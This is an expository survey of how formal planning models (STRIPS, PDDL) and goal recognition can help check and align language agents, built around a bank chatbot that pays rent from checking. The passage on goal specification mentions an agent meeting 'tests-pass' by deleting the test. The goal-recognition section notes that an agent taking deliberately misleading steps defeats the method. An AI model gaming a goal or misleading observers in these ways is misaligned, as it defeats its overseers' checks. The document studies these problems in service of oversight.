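# Formal Planning Models and the Alignment of Language Agents

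## Planning models and language agents

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to work out what to do from an explicit description of a task. The description lists the relevant facts, the actions an agent can take, what each action requires and changes, and the goal. A program called a planner then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Researchers have also built methods that use the same kind of description to infer an agent's goal from its actions, or to identify the misunderstanding that caused a user to be surprised by a plan.

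A language agent is a large language model that pursues a task over many steps by choosing actions or tool calls and reading the results. It may edit a code base, book a trip or move money between accounts. It normally works without a formal planning model, and whatever it has learned about how actions change the world is in its weights and activations. Planning methods require a planning model, so how far they apply to a language agent depends on which parts of that planning model someone can write down, infer or do without.

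Alignment here means that the agent pursues what its user intends, and that people can tell whether it does. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) addresses the first part, using the usual AI safety formulation that an agent pursuing its specified objective should thereby satisfy the user's real objective. Most research on this problem writes objectives as reward functions, which are numerical scores for outcomes, and attributes much of the problem to the difficulty of writing them. Mechergui and Sreedharan replaced the reward function with a simple goal in a task without chance, and found that misalignment could still occur. Users choose instructions based on what they believe the agent can and will do. If those beliefs are wrong, the agent can follow an instruction exactly and still produce a result the user never wanted. Planning models are a good place to begin because, in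 a setting this simple, one can at least identify the fact or action on which the user and agent differ.

### What a planning model contains

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, define a planning model as a tuple M = ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩. F is a set of facts, called fluents, each of which is true or false. A is the set of actions, I is the initial state, G is the goal, and C is a function that gives every action a positive cost. This formalism is called STRIPS, after a planner from the early 1970s, and it is still the field's working definition. For example, *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026) uses nearly the same definition, but also allows an action to require certain facts to be false.

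A state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. Any fact missing from the set is false, so a model with n facts has 2ⁿ possible states. Each action a carries three lists: its preconditions pre(a), its add effects add(a) and its delete effects del(a). The agent can execute a in a state s only if pre(a) ⊆ s, and the new state is then

s′ = (s ∖ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

An action leaves unchanged every fact it neither adds nor deletes. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state in which the goal holds, with each action executable when its turn comes. The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions, and a plan is optimal if no other plan has a lower cost. If every action costs 1, the optimal plans are the shortest ones.

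The goal G is also a set of facts, but it describes only part of a state. Every state s with G ⊆ s is a goal state, whatever else is true in it. Whoever writes the model therefore doesn't have to describe the whole desired world. A planner also treats every fact outside G as free to change, and much of what follows depends on this.

### The rent example

*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) describes a bank's chatbot that is asked to pay a user's rent. The user expects it to schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month. Instead, the chatbot picks the optimal plan, which is to pay immediately from the checking account. This empties the account, and the user incurs overdraft fees with no money left to pay them.

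The rent example is a small planning model that keeps the core of this case but leaves out the dates and fees. Its five facts are funds-in-checking, verified, card-linked, limit-raised and rent-paid. Only funds-in-checking is true at the start. The user's stated goal is rent-paid. The model has five actions, each with a cost of 1.

| Action | Needs | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay-from-checking | funds-in-checking | rent-paid | funds-in-checking |
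| verify-identity | nothing | verified | nothing |
| link-card | verified | card-linked | nothing |
| schedule-card-payment | card-linked | rent-paid | nothing |
| raise-limit | verified | limit-raised | nothing |

The one-step plan is pay-from-checking. Its precondition holds in the initial state {funds-in-checking}, and executing it gives the state {rent-paid}. The three-step plan is verify-identity, link-card, schedule-card-payment. The first action adds verified, which is a precondition of link-card. The second adds card-linked, which is a precondition of schedule-card-payment. The final state is {funds-in-checking, verified, card-linked, rent-paid}. Both plans are valid for the stated goal, but the first has a cost of 1 and the second a cost of 3, so an optimal planner returns pay-from-checking.

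The planning here is faultless. The model has 32 possible states, and the agent can reach 12 of them from the start. The rent is paid in seven of those 12, and the checking account still has money in only two of the seven. The user wanted one of those two states but gave a goal that all seven satisfy. If the goal had been both rent-paid and funds-in-checking, the three-step plan would have been optimal, because pay-from-checking removes the funds and no action puts them back.

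The action raise-limit serves a request for a higher credit limit and is not used to pay the rent. Both tasks have to begin with verify-identity, so someone who watches the chatbot verify the user's identity cannot yet tell which task it is working on.

### The same model in PDDL

Planners usually read their models in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. As Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, explain, a PDDL description has two parts. A domain file holds the types of objects, the relations that can hold between them and the actions. A task file names the particular objects and gives the initial state and the goal. In the domain file of the rent example, the fateful action looks like this:

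```
(:action pay-from-checking
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (funds-in-checking)
  :effect (and (rent-paid)
               (not (funds-in-checking))))
```

The word "not" inside the effect marks a delete. The task file adds two lines of substance:

```
(:init (funds-in-checking))
(:goal (rent-paid))
```

The initial state lists only what is true. PDDL treats every unlisted fact as false, as *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) explains. Leaving out card-linked therefore means that the bank has no card on file, even if whoever wrote the initial state merely forgot to include it.

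A bank's real domain file would have one payment action with variables, such as ?account and ?bill, rather than a separate action for every account and bill. A planner would then replace the variables with specific objects, a step called grounding. In Blocksworld, the field's standard toy domain of stacking blocks, grounding turns the relation (on ?x ?y) into on_a_b, on_b_a and so on. The rent example is small enough to write in grounded form from the start.

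Language models can also work from PDDL files, and now do so about as well as planners. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 tasks, and the best classical planner solved 234. However, people don't ordinarily give language agents PDDL files.

### What a language agent has instead

A chatbot at a real bank would start with descriptions of its tools and a prompt containing the operator's instructions and the user's request. As it works, it builds up a history of its own calls and the replies. Zhu (2026) gives the general form in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. At step t, the agent has a task g and a history h = (o₀, a₀, …, oₜ) of observations and actions, and a policy π maps the two to a probability for each possible next action. This definition does not include preconditions, effects or costs. Any influence they have on the agent's choice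 comes through the text it has read and what the network learned in training.

Tool descriptions come closest to a written list of actions. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to outside software. Its specification, *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), gives each tool a unique name and metadata describing its schema, the form a call must take. Developers can also attach hints about effects. In the scheme described on the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), they can mark a tool as read-only or destructive, and the program that runs the agent might approve a read-only tool automatically and ask the user to confirm a destructive one. Marking pay-from-checking as destructive could have saved the user's money. But the mark gives much less information than a list of effects. It doesn't specify which fact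 the tool destroys, and it can't express the condition that a card payment fails until the bank has a card on file.

*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) compares what a reliable agent needs to know about its task with how current language agents represent that knowledge. It finds the knowledge scattered across prompts, weights, stored documents, tools and the code that controls the loop, where it is hard to inspect and update. Tools are described in ordinary language, although a PDDL specification could state their preconditions and effects. The agent reconstructs the task at every call. This classification is drawn from the literature on such agents, not from measurements of any one of them, but it corresponds closely to the parts of a planning model.

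| Part of the planning model | In the rent example | In a language agent |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and current state | five named facts, each true or false | a history of messages and tool replies, from which the network must work out what is true now |
| Actions | five, with preconditions and effects | tool names, call formats and descriptions in prose |
| Initial state | funds-in-checking | whatever the prompt mentions or a tool call reveals |
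| Goal | rent-paid | a request in ordinary language, interpreted afresh at each call |
| Cost | 1 for each action | no stated costs, only tendencies left by training |

An implicit world model fills the gaps in the right-hand column. It is whatever the network has learned about how actions change the world, held in its weights and activations rather than written down. An explicit world model is a separate object that people can examine or query without running the agent. Explicitness comes in degrees, and a planning model is explicit in the strongest sense because anyone can read its preconditions directly. Zhu describes a less explicit case, in which web agents consult a separately trained network to predict what a site will do after an action. A developer can query that network, but nobody can read a list of preconditions from it.

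The term "world model" has two senses that are easy to confuse. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses it for a representation of the state. In this sense, a network uses a world model if its computation from input to output passes through an intermediate stage that matches a simplified state of the world, as when the controller of a robot vacuum cleaner encodes the robot's position on a floor plan. The paper adds conditions to rule out matches that follow trivially from the data or the task, and it leaves the effects of actions to later work. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a model of those effects, defined as an approximation, within some bounded error, of the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. It also proves that any agent competent at a wide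 enough range of multi-step goals must have learned such a model. The formula for s′ given earlier is a model of this second kind in which every probability is 0 or 1.

A network could satisfy one sense and fail the other. For example, it might correctly encode that the checking account holds money but be wrong about what pay-from-checking does to that money. Zhu gives a reason to expect such gaps. A model trained to predict text can learn a good deal about actions and their consequences, because text is full of descriptions of them, but the ability to produce plausible continuations does not guarantee accurate predictions about unfamiliar interventions or over long interactions.

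### Model, goal and behaviour

Richens and colleagues organise the methods around a model of the environment, a goal, and the agent's behaviour. Each method takes two of these as given and solves for the third.

Planning takes the model and the goal and derives behaviour. From the rent model and the goal rent-paid it derives pay-from-checking.

Goal recognition infers an agent's goal from the model and the agent's behaviour. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), call this "planning in reverse", though the observer usually sees only part of the plan. Suppose an observer of the chatbot sees verify-identity and then link-card. Linking a card doesn't help to get a higher limit, and an agent that wanted only to pay the rent wouldn't need to do it, so the most likely goal is to pay the rent and keep the money in the account.

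A third kind of inference derives the model from the behaviour and the goal. Suppose the observer instead knows that the chatbot's only goal is to get the rent paid and that it plans well. The observer can then infer from the same detour that, in the chatbot's model, pay-from-checking is either unavailable or no better than the three steps it took.

So the same actions support a conclusion about the goal or about the model, depending on which the observer holds fixed. For a language agent, neither is written down, and the agent may also plan badly. More observations help if they come from different situations. Richens and colleagues note that even an optimal agent's reward function is fully determined only by its behaviour across several environments, and that recovering the environment's dynamics likewise requires behaviour under several goals. In the rent example, one could repeat the request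 with link-card disabled. If the chatbot now pays from the checking account, that action was in its model all along, and the earlier detour reflected a goal of keeping the money there. If it does nothing, the observer still can't tell whether it lacks the action or refuses to spend the funds.

### The tools and what they take for granted

The planning tools that bear on alignment are few enough to list.

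- A plan validator executes a plan in a planning model and reports the first unmet precondition or goal. Its verdict carries over to the real task only if the model is right.
- Goal recognition compares an agent's observed actions with the plans for several candidate goals. Inverse planning does so by asking how likely a roughly rational planner would be to act as observed under each goal. Both need the model, the list of candidates and an agent that tends to avoid waste.
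- A landmark is a fact or action that every plan for a given goal must include, so an observer can check how many of a goal's landmarks an agent has reached. The landmarks come from the model. For rent-paid alone, no action is a landmark, because the two plans share none; once funds-in-checking joins the goal, all three steps of the card route become landmarks.
- Model reconciliation explains a plan by telling the user the differences between two models that make the plan look wrong. It needs the agent's model and also the user model, the planning model that the user believes the agent is working with.
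- Contrastive explanation answers a question such as "why not the card?". In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), the question becomes an extra constraint on the planning problem, which requires a model that a planner can solve a second time.
- Goal elicitation, in the version of Mechergui and Sreedharan, starts from a plan that the user proposes, simulates it in the user model and asks which of the resulting facts the user cares about. It needs the user model, and user and agent must describe the world with the same facts.

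Three assumptions recur in this list. The most basic is that the model is known. Masters and Vered, in *What's the Context?* (2021), collected 20 assumptions behind model-based goal recognition and report that they had not at first meant to include this one, because it seemed self-evident. They also report that researchers assume by default that the observer and the agent share one model, and that the agent has a single goal that stays the same throughout. A bank's engineers could write a planning model of their own tools, but the chatbot may believe something different about how the bank works. If it wrongly believes that pay-from-checking leaves the balance intact, its choice of that action is no evidence that it is indifferent to the balance. Planners can tolerate some ignorance if someone lists what is uncertain. Sreedharan and colleagues describe models in which some preconditions and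 effects are marked "possible", so that k such entries give 2ᵏ candidate models. For example, if the only uncertainty is whether schedule-card-payment also needs limit-raised, there are two rent models, and the card route takes four steps in one of them.

The second assumption is that the agent is roughly rational. In their first paper on the subject, from 2009, Ramírez and Geffner assumed that agents act optimally, so a single wasted step could rule out every candidate goal. Their 2010 version only makes lower-cost plans more likely than higher-cost ones, which is the sense of "rational" that Masters and Vered recommend. Masters and Vered also point out that observers generally judge waste by their own costs rather than the agent's, a problem that the weaker assumption does not remove. A chatbot that takes three steps where one would do looks wasteful if every action costs 1, but prudent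 if emptying an account costs 10. Since a language agent has no stated cost function, the observer has to supply the costs, and the inferred goal can depend on them.

The third assumption is that the user's model is known. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, explain a plan by changing the human's model until the plan is optimal in it. Suppose the user thinks that the chatbot has no access to the checking account. In that user's model, the three-step plan is the only way to pay the rent, and the explanation is a single correction, that pay-from-checking exists. Finding that correction requires knowing what the user believed. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) describes the idea as independent of how the two models are represented, so it doesn't require PDDL, but both models must still exist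 in a form that allows comparison. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) considers even this too much to ask in assistive robotics, because users would find it cumbersome to spell out everything they believe about the robot. Its system uses a language model to guess the difference between the two models from the user's question. Sreedharan and colleagues loosen the assumption in other ways, using an incomplete user model, a substitute learned from people's reactions, or a prototype of the typical user.

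## Writing down a planning model and checking it

Using planning tools on a language agent's task requires a planning model. A person can write one by hand from the tool documentation, a language model can translate the documentation into PDDL or program code, or a learning algorithm can infer one from execution traces, which are records of what an agent did and what happened next. In the rent example, the goal of all three methods is a model of how the bank really behaves, which may differ from what the chatbot believes about the bank, even if the chatbot drafted the model.

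### Three routes to a model

A bank engineer who writes the rent model by hand can include rules that no tool description mentions, such as refusing to link a card for an unverified user. A small hand-written model can also cover a lot. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses only four types of object and seven actions to represent the stories in three benchmarks about what people know and want. The main drawback is upkeep. *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) points out that an agent may have hundreds of tools, and that someone has to update every precondition as interfaces and behaviour change.

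A language model can draft the same preconditions quickly and redraft them whenever the documentation changes. It can also fill gaps from general knowledge, since many texts about banks mention identity checks. But its wrong guesses are as plausible as its right ones.

The draft can also be program code instead of PDDL. In *CASSANDRA* (2026), Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues have a language model write separate functions for an action's preconditions, its effects and changes that happen without any action, such as salary payments. Code can do arithmetic, so a rent model in this form could track the actual balance. The system then corrects the draft against recorded transitions. It distinguishes preconditions that are too strict, which forbid an action that succeeded, from those that are too permissive, which allow an action that failed. For each error, the language model proposes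 several changes, each to a single function, and the system accepts one only if it also improves predictions on held-out transitions. A separate statistical model covers random outcomes such as the number of customers. However, classical planners expect PDDL, and arbitrary code gives them no list of preconditions to analyse.

Learning from traces has a longer history in planning, where it is called action model learning. *Towards Action Model Learning for Player Modeling* (2021) defines the input as a set of traces, each alternating between states and actions (s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, s₂, …), and the output as the preconditions and effects of every action. The learner infers an action's effects by comparing the states before and after it, and its preconditions by elimination.

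Suppose the bank's log holds one successful run of the card route, in which link-card succeeded in the state {funds-in-checking, verified}. No fact missing from that state, such as limit-raised, can be a precondition. A cautious learner keeps both facts in the state as preconditions, which makes its model too strict. A second run, in which the user links a card after emptying the account, eliminates funds-in-checking. A failed call can also confirm a precondition. If link-card fails in the initial state, where funds-in-checking is true, then verified must be a precondition, because it is the only candidate that was false.

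Logs of a competent agent contain few failures and little variety. The experiments in *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) therefore interrupt expert plans with random applicable actions 20% of the time. A bank can take random actions in a test system but can hardly risk them on real customer accounts.

Babu and Iyer compared documentation and traces directly, on 100 invented tools for calendars, email, files and similar work. Language models inferred a "contract" for each tool, which listed the facts it requires, the facts it produces and a risk label. A filter then used the contracts to show an agent only the tool it needed next. The filter showed the right tool at 84.1% of 283 steps with contracts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from documentation, and at every step with contracts from traces. For example, the documentation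 of a calendar search mentions a list of events, but the next tool needs the identifier of one particular event, which appears in the traces. However, the traces came mainly from successful runs of the benchmark's own tasks, so they covered the transitions the test required, whereas real logs have more gaps.

A model learned from traces may also describe only the agent's habits. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built automata that record which kind of step follows which in the logs of language agents. Across twelve datasets, the automata were compact, with 7 to 43 states, and some features drawn from them helped predict failed runs. But they contain no preconditions or effects. If the chatbot always verifies before it links a card, the automaton is the same whether the bank enforces that order or it is only the chatbot's habit. Cho and colleagues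 also cite a 1967 result that observed runs alone, without examples of impossible ones, are not enough to identify the automaton that generated them.

### From text to PDDL, step by step

*LLMs as Planning Modelers* (Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise, 2025) surveys about 80 works in which language models help build planning models or planners. It distinguishes systems that write the task file, systems that write the domain file and systems that write both. A full pipeline has to do the following.

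1. **Types and predicates.** The language model decides what kinds of object exist and which facts about them matter. For the bank these might be accounts, cards and bills, with predicates such as (linked ?card). If it includes no predicate for a completed identity check, no later step can require one.

2. **Action schemas.** Each tool becomes an action with parameters, preconditions and effects. Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, have the language model write one action at a time, show it the predicates already in use and ask it to reuse them. Otherwise verify-identity might add "identity-verified" while link-card requires "user-verified", and the planner would treat the two as unrelated facts.

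3. **Initial state.** The language model lists what is true now, and a single omission can make the task unsolvable. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, describe a delivery task whose generated file correctly named the package, the truck and the destination but left out a connection between two locations. The file parsed, but the truck could not move.

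4. **Goal.** The user's request becomes a set of facts. This step translates what the user said, and goals that the user left out need separate treatment.

5. **Repair.** Programs check the files and return error messages, and the language model tries again.

*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) turns the repair loop into an agent. A language model creates and edits the two files over as many as 50 rounds, choosing which check to run next. The validator VAL rejects any edit that breaks the syntax. If the planner finds the task unsolvable, the agent receives a summary of the planner's log, including how many facts and actions are reachable and how many actions have impossible preconditions. If the planner finds a plan, a second language model checks it against the original description for steps that could not work. The second model is not given the PDDL, so that a tidy file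 cannot influence its assessment of the plan.

### What each check can miss

Suppose that the language model translates the bank's tools correctly except for one omission, the precondition of link-card:

```
(:action link-card
  :parameters ()
  :precondition ()
  :effect (card-linked))
```

The file parses, because an empty precondition is legal PDDL.

It also passes a solvability check. For the goal of paying the rent and keeping the funds, the planner returns link-card, schedule-card-payment, which is one step shorter than the true optimum. The first step fails at the real bank. A solvability check cannot catch a missing precondition, because deleting a precondition leaves every old plan executable and can only add new ones. It tends to expose missing facts and excessive preconditions. *UniDomain* (2025), a system for robot tasks, sends a model back for revision if the planner solves fewer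 than three of five generated test problems. A language model then checks whether the plan for the hardest solved problem violates common sense. Catching the error in the rent example this way would require knowing that banks verify people before linking their cards.

Running a known good plan doesn't help here either, because the correct three-step plan is still valid in the faulty model, even though the model makes verify-identity unnecessary. A known bad plan would reveal the error, since the faulty model accepts link-card as a first step and the bank refuses it. But somebody must already have collected bad plans.

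If a reference model exists, a planner can generate test plans from both sides. Oswald and colleagues take a set P of plans from the reference model and a set P′ from the generated one, execute each set in the other model, and average the two success rates:

score = ½ (share of P valid in the generated model + share of P′ valid in the reference model).

With only the optimal plan from each side, the faulty rent model scores ½(1 + 0) = 50%. A model with the opposite error, in which schedule-card-payment wrongly requires limit-raised, also scores ½(0 + 1) = 50%, because the true plan fails in it while its own four-step plan works at the bank. Reading the two halves of the score separately shows whether a model is too permissive or too strict.

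Checking landmarks takes less work. Verify-identity is a landmark for paying the rent and keeping the funds, meaning that every valid plan must include it. The faulty model's plan omits it, which proves the model wrong. Oswald and colleagues fed such violations back to the language models and found them about as useful as detailed reports on failed plans.

One can also compare the text of the two models by counting matching preconditions and effects. The usual measure is F1, which combines the share of generated items that are correct with the share of correct items that the generator found. The true rent model has four preconditions and the faulty one has three of them, which gives an F1 of 86% even though the faulty model's best plan fails at the first step. A correct model can also score badly if it represents the facts differently.

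Trying the plan in the real environment is the most direct check, but it tests only the actions in the plan. If the goal is rent-paid alone, the faulty model yields pay-from-checking, which the bank executes successfully. The error in link-card goes unnoticed until a different request needs that action. Some facts also cannot be observed. *Learning Hierarchical Domain Models Through Environment-Grounded Interaction* (2025) uses a robot simulator to check preconditions and effects with programs that detect predicates, but predicates that the language model invented have no detector and go unchecked.

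### How often language models get it right

Success depends heavily on how much of the planning model the language model has to invent. Goals are the easiest part to translate. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six language models on the informal goals of video game testers. All six translated more than 92% correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. The remaining failures came from ambiguous wording and from things the domain could not express.

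Whole task files are harder to write, even when the domain file is supplied. Jiang and colleagues tested small open models on 1,000 tasks from 13 domains. Syntax was not the main obstacle for Llama 3.1-8B, since 76.3% of its files parsed but the planner could solve only 9.7% of those. After the model was trained on correct examples, 85.7% of its files parsed and the planner could solve 80.1% of those.

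The standard benchmark for domain files is *Text2World* (2025), by Hu, Chen and colleagues. It has 101 test domains. The language model receives the predicates and a general description of each action, and must supply the preconditions and effects. The best model at the time, DeepSeek-R1, produced files that parsed in 72.3% of cases, and in 89.1% after three rounds of syntax correction. Its F1 for preconditions was 57.6% before correction and 65.0% after. Files that don't parse count as zero in these averages, so F1 must have been about 80% for files that parsed at once and only about 44% for those that parsed only after correction. Fixing the syntax evidently did little to fix the content. Hu and colleagues also checked a different model's output by hand, and most of the errors they found were missing preconditions or effects, as in the faulty rent model. When they asked a language model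 to judge the generated actions, its verdicts barely agreed with those of human annotators (a kappa of 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Oswald and colleagues set a stricter standard, since a perfect score requires every sampled plan to work in both directions. Their descriptions also gave more detail, often spelling out preconditions and effects. Each model had 160 runs over eight domains. Without feedback, gpt-5-mini wrote a perfect domain 17 times and gpt-5-nano 30 times. The best result with feedback was 46. Results varied widely between domains. With or without feedback, gpt-5-nano never got a perfect model of one Pac-Man domain, but it often did for a simpler variant. The feedback came from plans and landmarks of the true model, which a developer facing a new task doesn't have.

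Laule and colleagues gave PDDLCoder no such help. They supplied only a general description, the names of the actions, the objects, the initial state and the goal, then ran the resulting plans in a simulator that contained the true rules. With DeepSeek v4 Flash, PDDLCoder produced working plans for 95 of 106 problems (89.6%). Without the language model that reviews plans, it still produced plans for 101 problems, all of which would have passed a check for solvability alone, but 28 of those plans failed in the simulator.

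That reviewer was useful even though Hu and colleagues had found language models to be poor judges of PDDL. It was a newer model, and its task was easier because a list of concrete steps is simpler to assess than a set of rules. The 89.6% still measures plans rather than planning models. Each problem tests one plan, once, so a domain file can pass despite a fault that the plan doesn't expose, as the faulty rent model does when the goal is only to pay the rent.

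Yi and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on the value of a supplied domain. GPT-4o read a story, translated its events into PDDL actions and answered questions about what the characters believed or wanted. In the full version, a program executed the actions in the hand-written domain and gave GPT-4o the resulting states. One variant left out the execution, and another had GPT-4o write the domain itself. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on each benchmark.

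| Version | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM | FanToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written domain, actions executed | 88.3 | 88.8 | 80.0 |
| Hand-written domain, no execution | 77.4 | 79.6 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4o's own domain | 74.9 | 78.9 | 69.7 |

So GPT-4o did worse with its own rules than with a sound vocabulary and no execution. These are reading questions rather than agent tasks. GPT-4o is also an old model, and most of the other tests used small or older models too, so today's strongest ones should do better. Still, the tests consistently show that language models translate reliably into rules that someone else has fixed but are much less reliable at working out the rules themselves.

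### Work that resists formalisation

The benchmarks are closed worlds with known rules, unlike the settings where a language agent browses the web, edits code or answers letters. The first difficulty in modelling those settings is listing the objects. A PDDL task file names every object in advance, and no action can create a new one. Modellers work around this with placeholders. In ChildSnack, a standard domain about making sandwiches, the task file lists the sandwiches before anyone has made them. A coding agent would need placeholders for every file and function it might write, and a web agent would need them for pages it has not yet seen.

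Size alone is less of a problem. In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) study short descriptions of huge tasks, such as ten thousand blocks with all the even-numbered ones in one stack. When language models had to write out the PDDL line by line, the two strongest succeeded on 80% and 90% of tasks with 300 children to feed but could not complete those with 1,000. When the models instead wrote a short program that generates the PDDL, their output was nearly independent of the task's size. This works because the facts in these tasks follow a pattern, unlike the contents of an inbox.

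Specifying goals is a second difficulty. *GIST-CMTF* (2026) notes that even accurate preconditions and effects can't guide tool selection until someone supplies a target state. "Fix the failing test" translates easily into a fact such as tests-pass, but an agent can make that fact true by deleting the test. "Write a reply that calms the client down" has no obvious translation. A modeler could add the predicate client-reassured as an effect of sending the reply, but then the model assumes success, and no tool reports whether the client is reassured.

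Side effects are the most serious difficulty, because in a planning model an action changes nothing beyond its listed effects. The rent example itself leaves out the overdraft fees, so a validator that executes pay-from-checking will find no fault with the plan. Babu and Iyer's contracts are weaker still, because they list what a tool requires and produces but not what it destroys. In that format, pay-from-checking requires funds and produces a paid rent, and only the risk label could hint at the emptied account. Babu and Iyer acknowledge that real tools have hard-to-model side effects, incomplete documentation and changing behaviour, and they recommend human review of contracts for tools that send, delete or share things.

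There is usually no reference model to compare with, either. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for language agents, notes that detailed checks need either recorded runs of the true environment or carefully built probes, and that neither extends easily to new domains. Even the model's vocabulary is partly a matter of choice. Babu and Iyer concede that one could reasonably describe a search tool as producing a list, an identifier or both.

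For such work, a planning model can specify little more than the conditions for taking consequential actions. For an agent that handles correspondence, a model might require recipient-confirmed and draft-approved before send, and leave the wording to the language model. A validator can then catch a letter sent without approval, but it can catch an improper disclosure in an approved letter only if someone anticipated the problem and found a way to detect it.

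## Inferring a goal from observed actions

Goal recognition infers an agent's goal from its actions. The standard problem consists of a planning model's facts and actions, an initial state, a set of candidate goals that includes the agent's real goal, and a sequence O of observed actions. O keeps the order in which the agent acted but may have gaps anywhere. For example, O may contain only link-card, and an observer can still work out that verify-identity came first. The output is either a probability for each candidate or the set of candidates tied for the highest rank.

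The observed agent can be a person, a robot or a language model. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (Pereira, 2020) distinguishes agents that help the observer, agents that obstruct the observer, and agents that don't know or don't care that they are being watched. Pereira's methods assume the third kind. An agent that deliberately takes misleading steps breaks the link between actions and goals that such methods rely on.

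Someone must also supply the list of candidate goals. Pattison and Long tried to do without one in *Domain Independent Goal Recognition*, which explains why this is hard. If an agent takes a shortest route to its goal, it also reaches every state along the way by a shortest route, so any of those states could be the goal. After verify-identity, for example, the goal "have the customer verified" fits perfectly. Their program therefore estimates how likely each fact is to be a goal from its role in the model. It favours facts that some action adds and no action needs or deletes, such as limit-raised. It gives negligible probability to the preconditions of any action that achieves such a fact. In the rent example, this second rule would dismiss funds-in-checking, the one thing the user wanted to protect, because pay-from-checking needs it.

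With a list, the rent example has three candidates:

- **A:** the rent is paid and the funds are still in checking.
- **B:** the rent is paid.
- **C:** the credit limit is raised.

The observer sees the chatbot run verify-identity and then link-card.

### Comparing the cheapest plans

Ramírez and Geffner measure how far out of its way an agent with each goal would have had to go to act as observed. For each goal G, a planner finds the cheapest plan that contains the observed actions in order, with cost c(G, O), and the cheapest plan that does not, with cost c(G, ¬O). The cost difference is

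D = c(G, O) − c(G, ¬O).

A positive D means that the observed actions were a detour for an agent with that goal. A negative D means that avoiding them would have cost more. The likelihood of the observations is then

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(bD)),

where b is a positive constant that expresses how closely the observer expects the agent to keep to cheap plans. Bayes' rule multiplies each likelihood by the prior probability of the goal and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

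P(G | O) = P(O | G) P(G) / Σ P(O | G′) P(G′), summed over all candidates G′.

Ordinary planners don't accept observations as input, so the method encodes them in the planning task. Each observed action gets an extra effect, a marker fact that becomes true only if the agent has already performed the earlier observed actions. In the rent example, verify-identity would add seen-1, and link-card would add seen-2 if seen-1 already held. The planner then solves the task twice for each candidate goal, once requiring seen-2 and once requiring its negation, so three candidates take six planner calls.

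With b = 1 and equal priors, the calculation gives the values below. A dash means that no such plan exists, so D is −∞ and the likelihood is 1.

| Observed so far | Goal | Cost with O | Cost without O | D | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verify-identity | A | 3 | – | −∞ | 1 | 0.44 |
| | B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| | C | 2 | – | −∞ | 1 | 0.44 |
| verify-identity, link-card | A | 3 | – | −∞ | 1 | 0.72 |
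| | B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| | C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

After the first action, A and C are equally likely, because every plan for either goal includes verify-identity. B is less likely, because an agent that only wanted to pay the rent could have done it in one step. The second action distinguishes A from C, because linking a card is unnecessary for getting a higher limit.

These numbers depend on several choices by the observer. A's final probability is only 0.52 with b = 0.1, which allows for a much more wasteful agent, and above 0.99 with b = 5. If pay-from-checking has a cost of 10, the card route becomes the lowest-cost way to pay the rent, and A and B both end at 0.44. The observer then can't tell whether the chatbot's goal is to keep the money or whether it merely finds spending it costly.

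An error in the planning model has a similar effect. Suppose the observer uses the faulty translation in which link-card lacks its precondition. Verify-identity then looks like a wasted step for A, and after both actions A and C are tied at 0.41. Pereira's thesis covers models that mark doubtful preconditions and effects as "possible". He adapted recognition methods to use these marks, and the adapted methods did better than the originals at most levels of incompleteness, but they don't protect against an omission that nobody has noticed.

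Ramírez and Geffner also acknowledge that the formula compares only the lowest-cost plan that contains the observed actions with the lowest-cost plan that doesn't, and ignores how many plans of each kind there are. If four plans of equal cost reach a goal and only one contains the observed actions, then D is 0 and the likelihood is one half. An agent that picked among the four at random would match the observations only a quarter of the time.

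Masters and Sardina, in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning*, simplified the calculation for agents moving around a map. They replaced c(G, ¬O) with the cost of the cheapest plan for G, with or without the observed actions. This cost doesn't depend on the observations, so it can be calculated in advance. They proved that D stays the same whenever the observed route is a detour for that goal. Their version took less than half the time. In the rent example, B and C keep their final values of D, while A's rises from minus infinity to 0. A's posterior drops from 0.72 to 0.56, but the ranking does not change.

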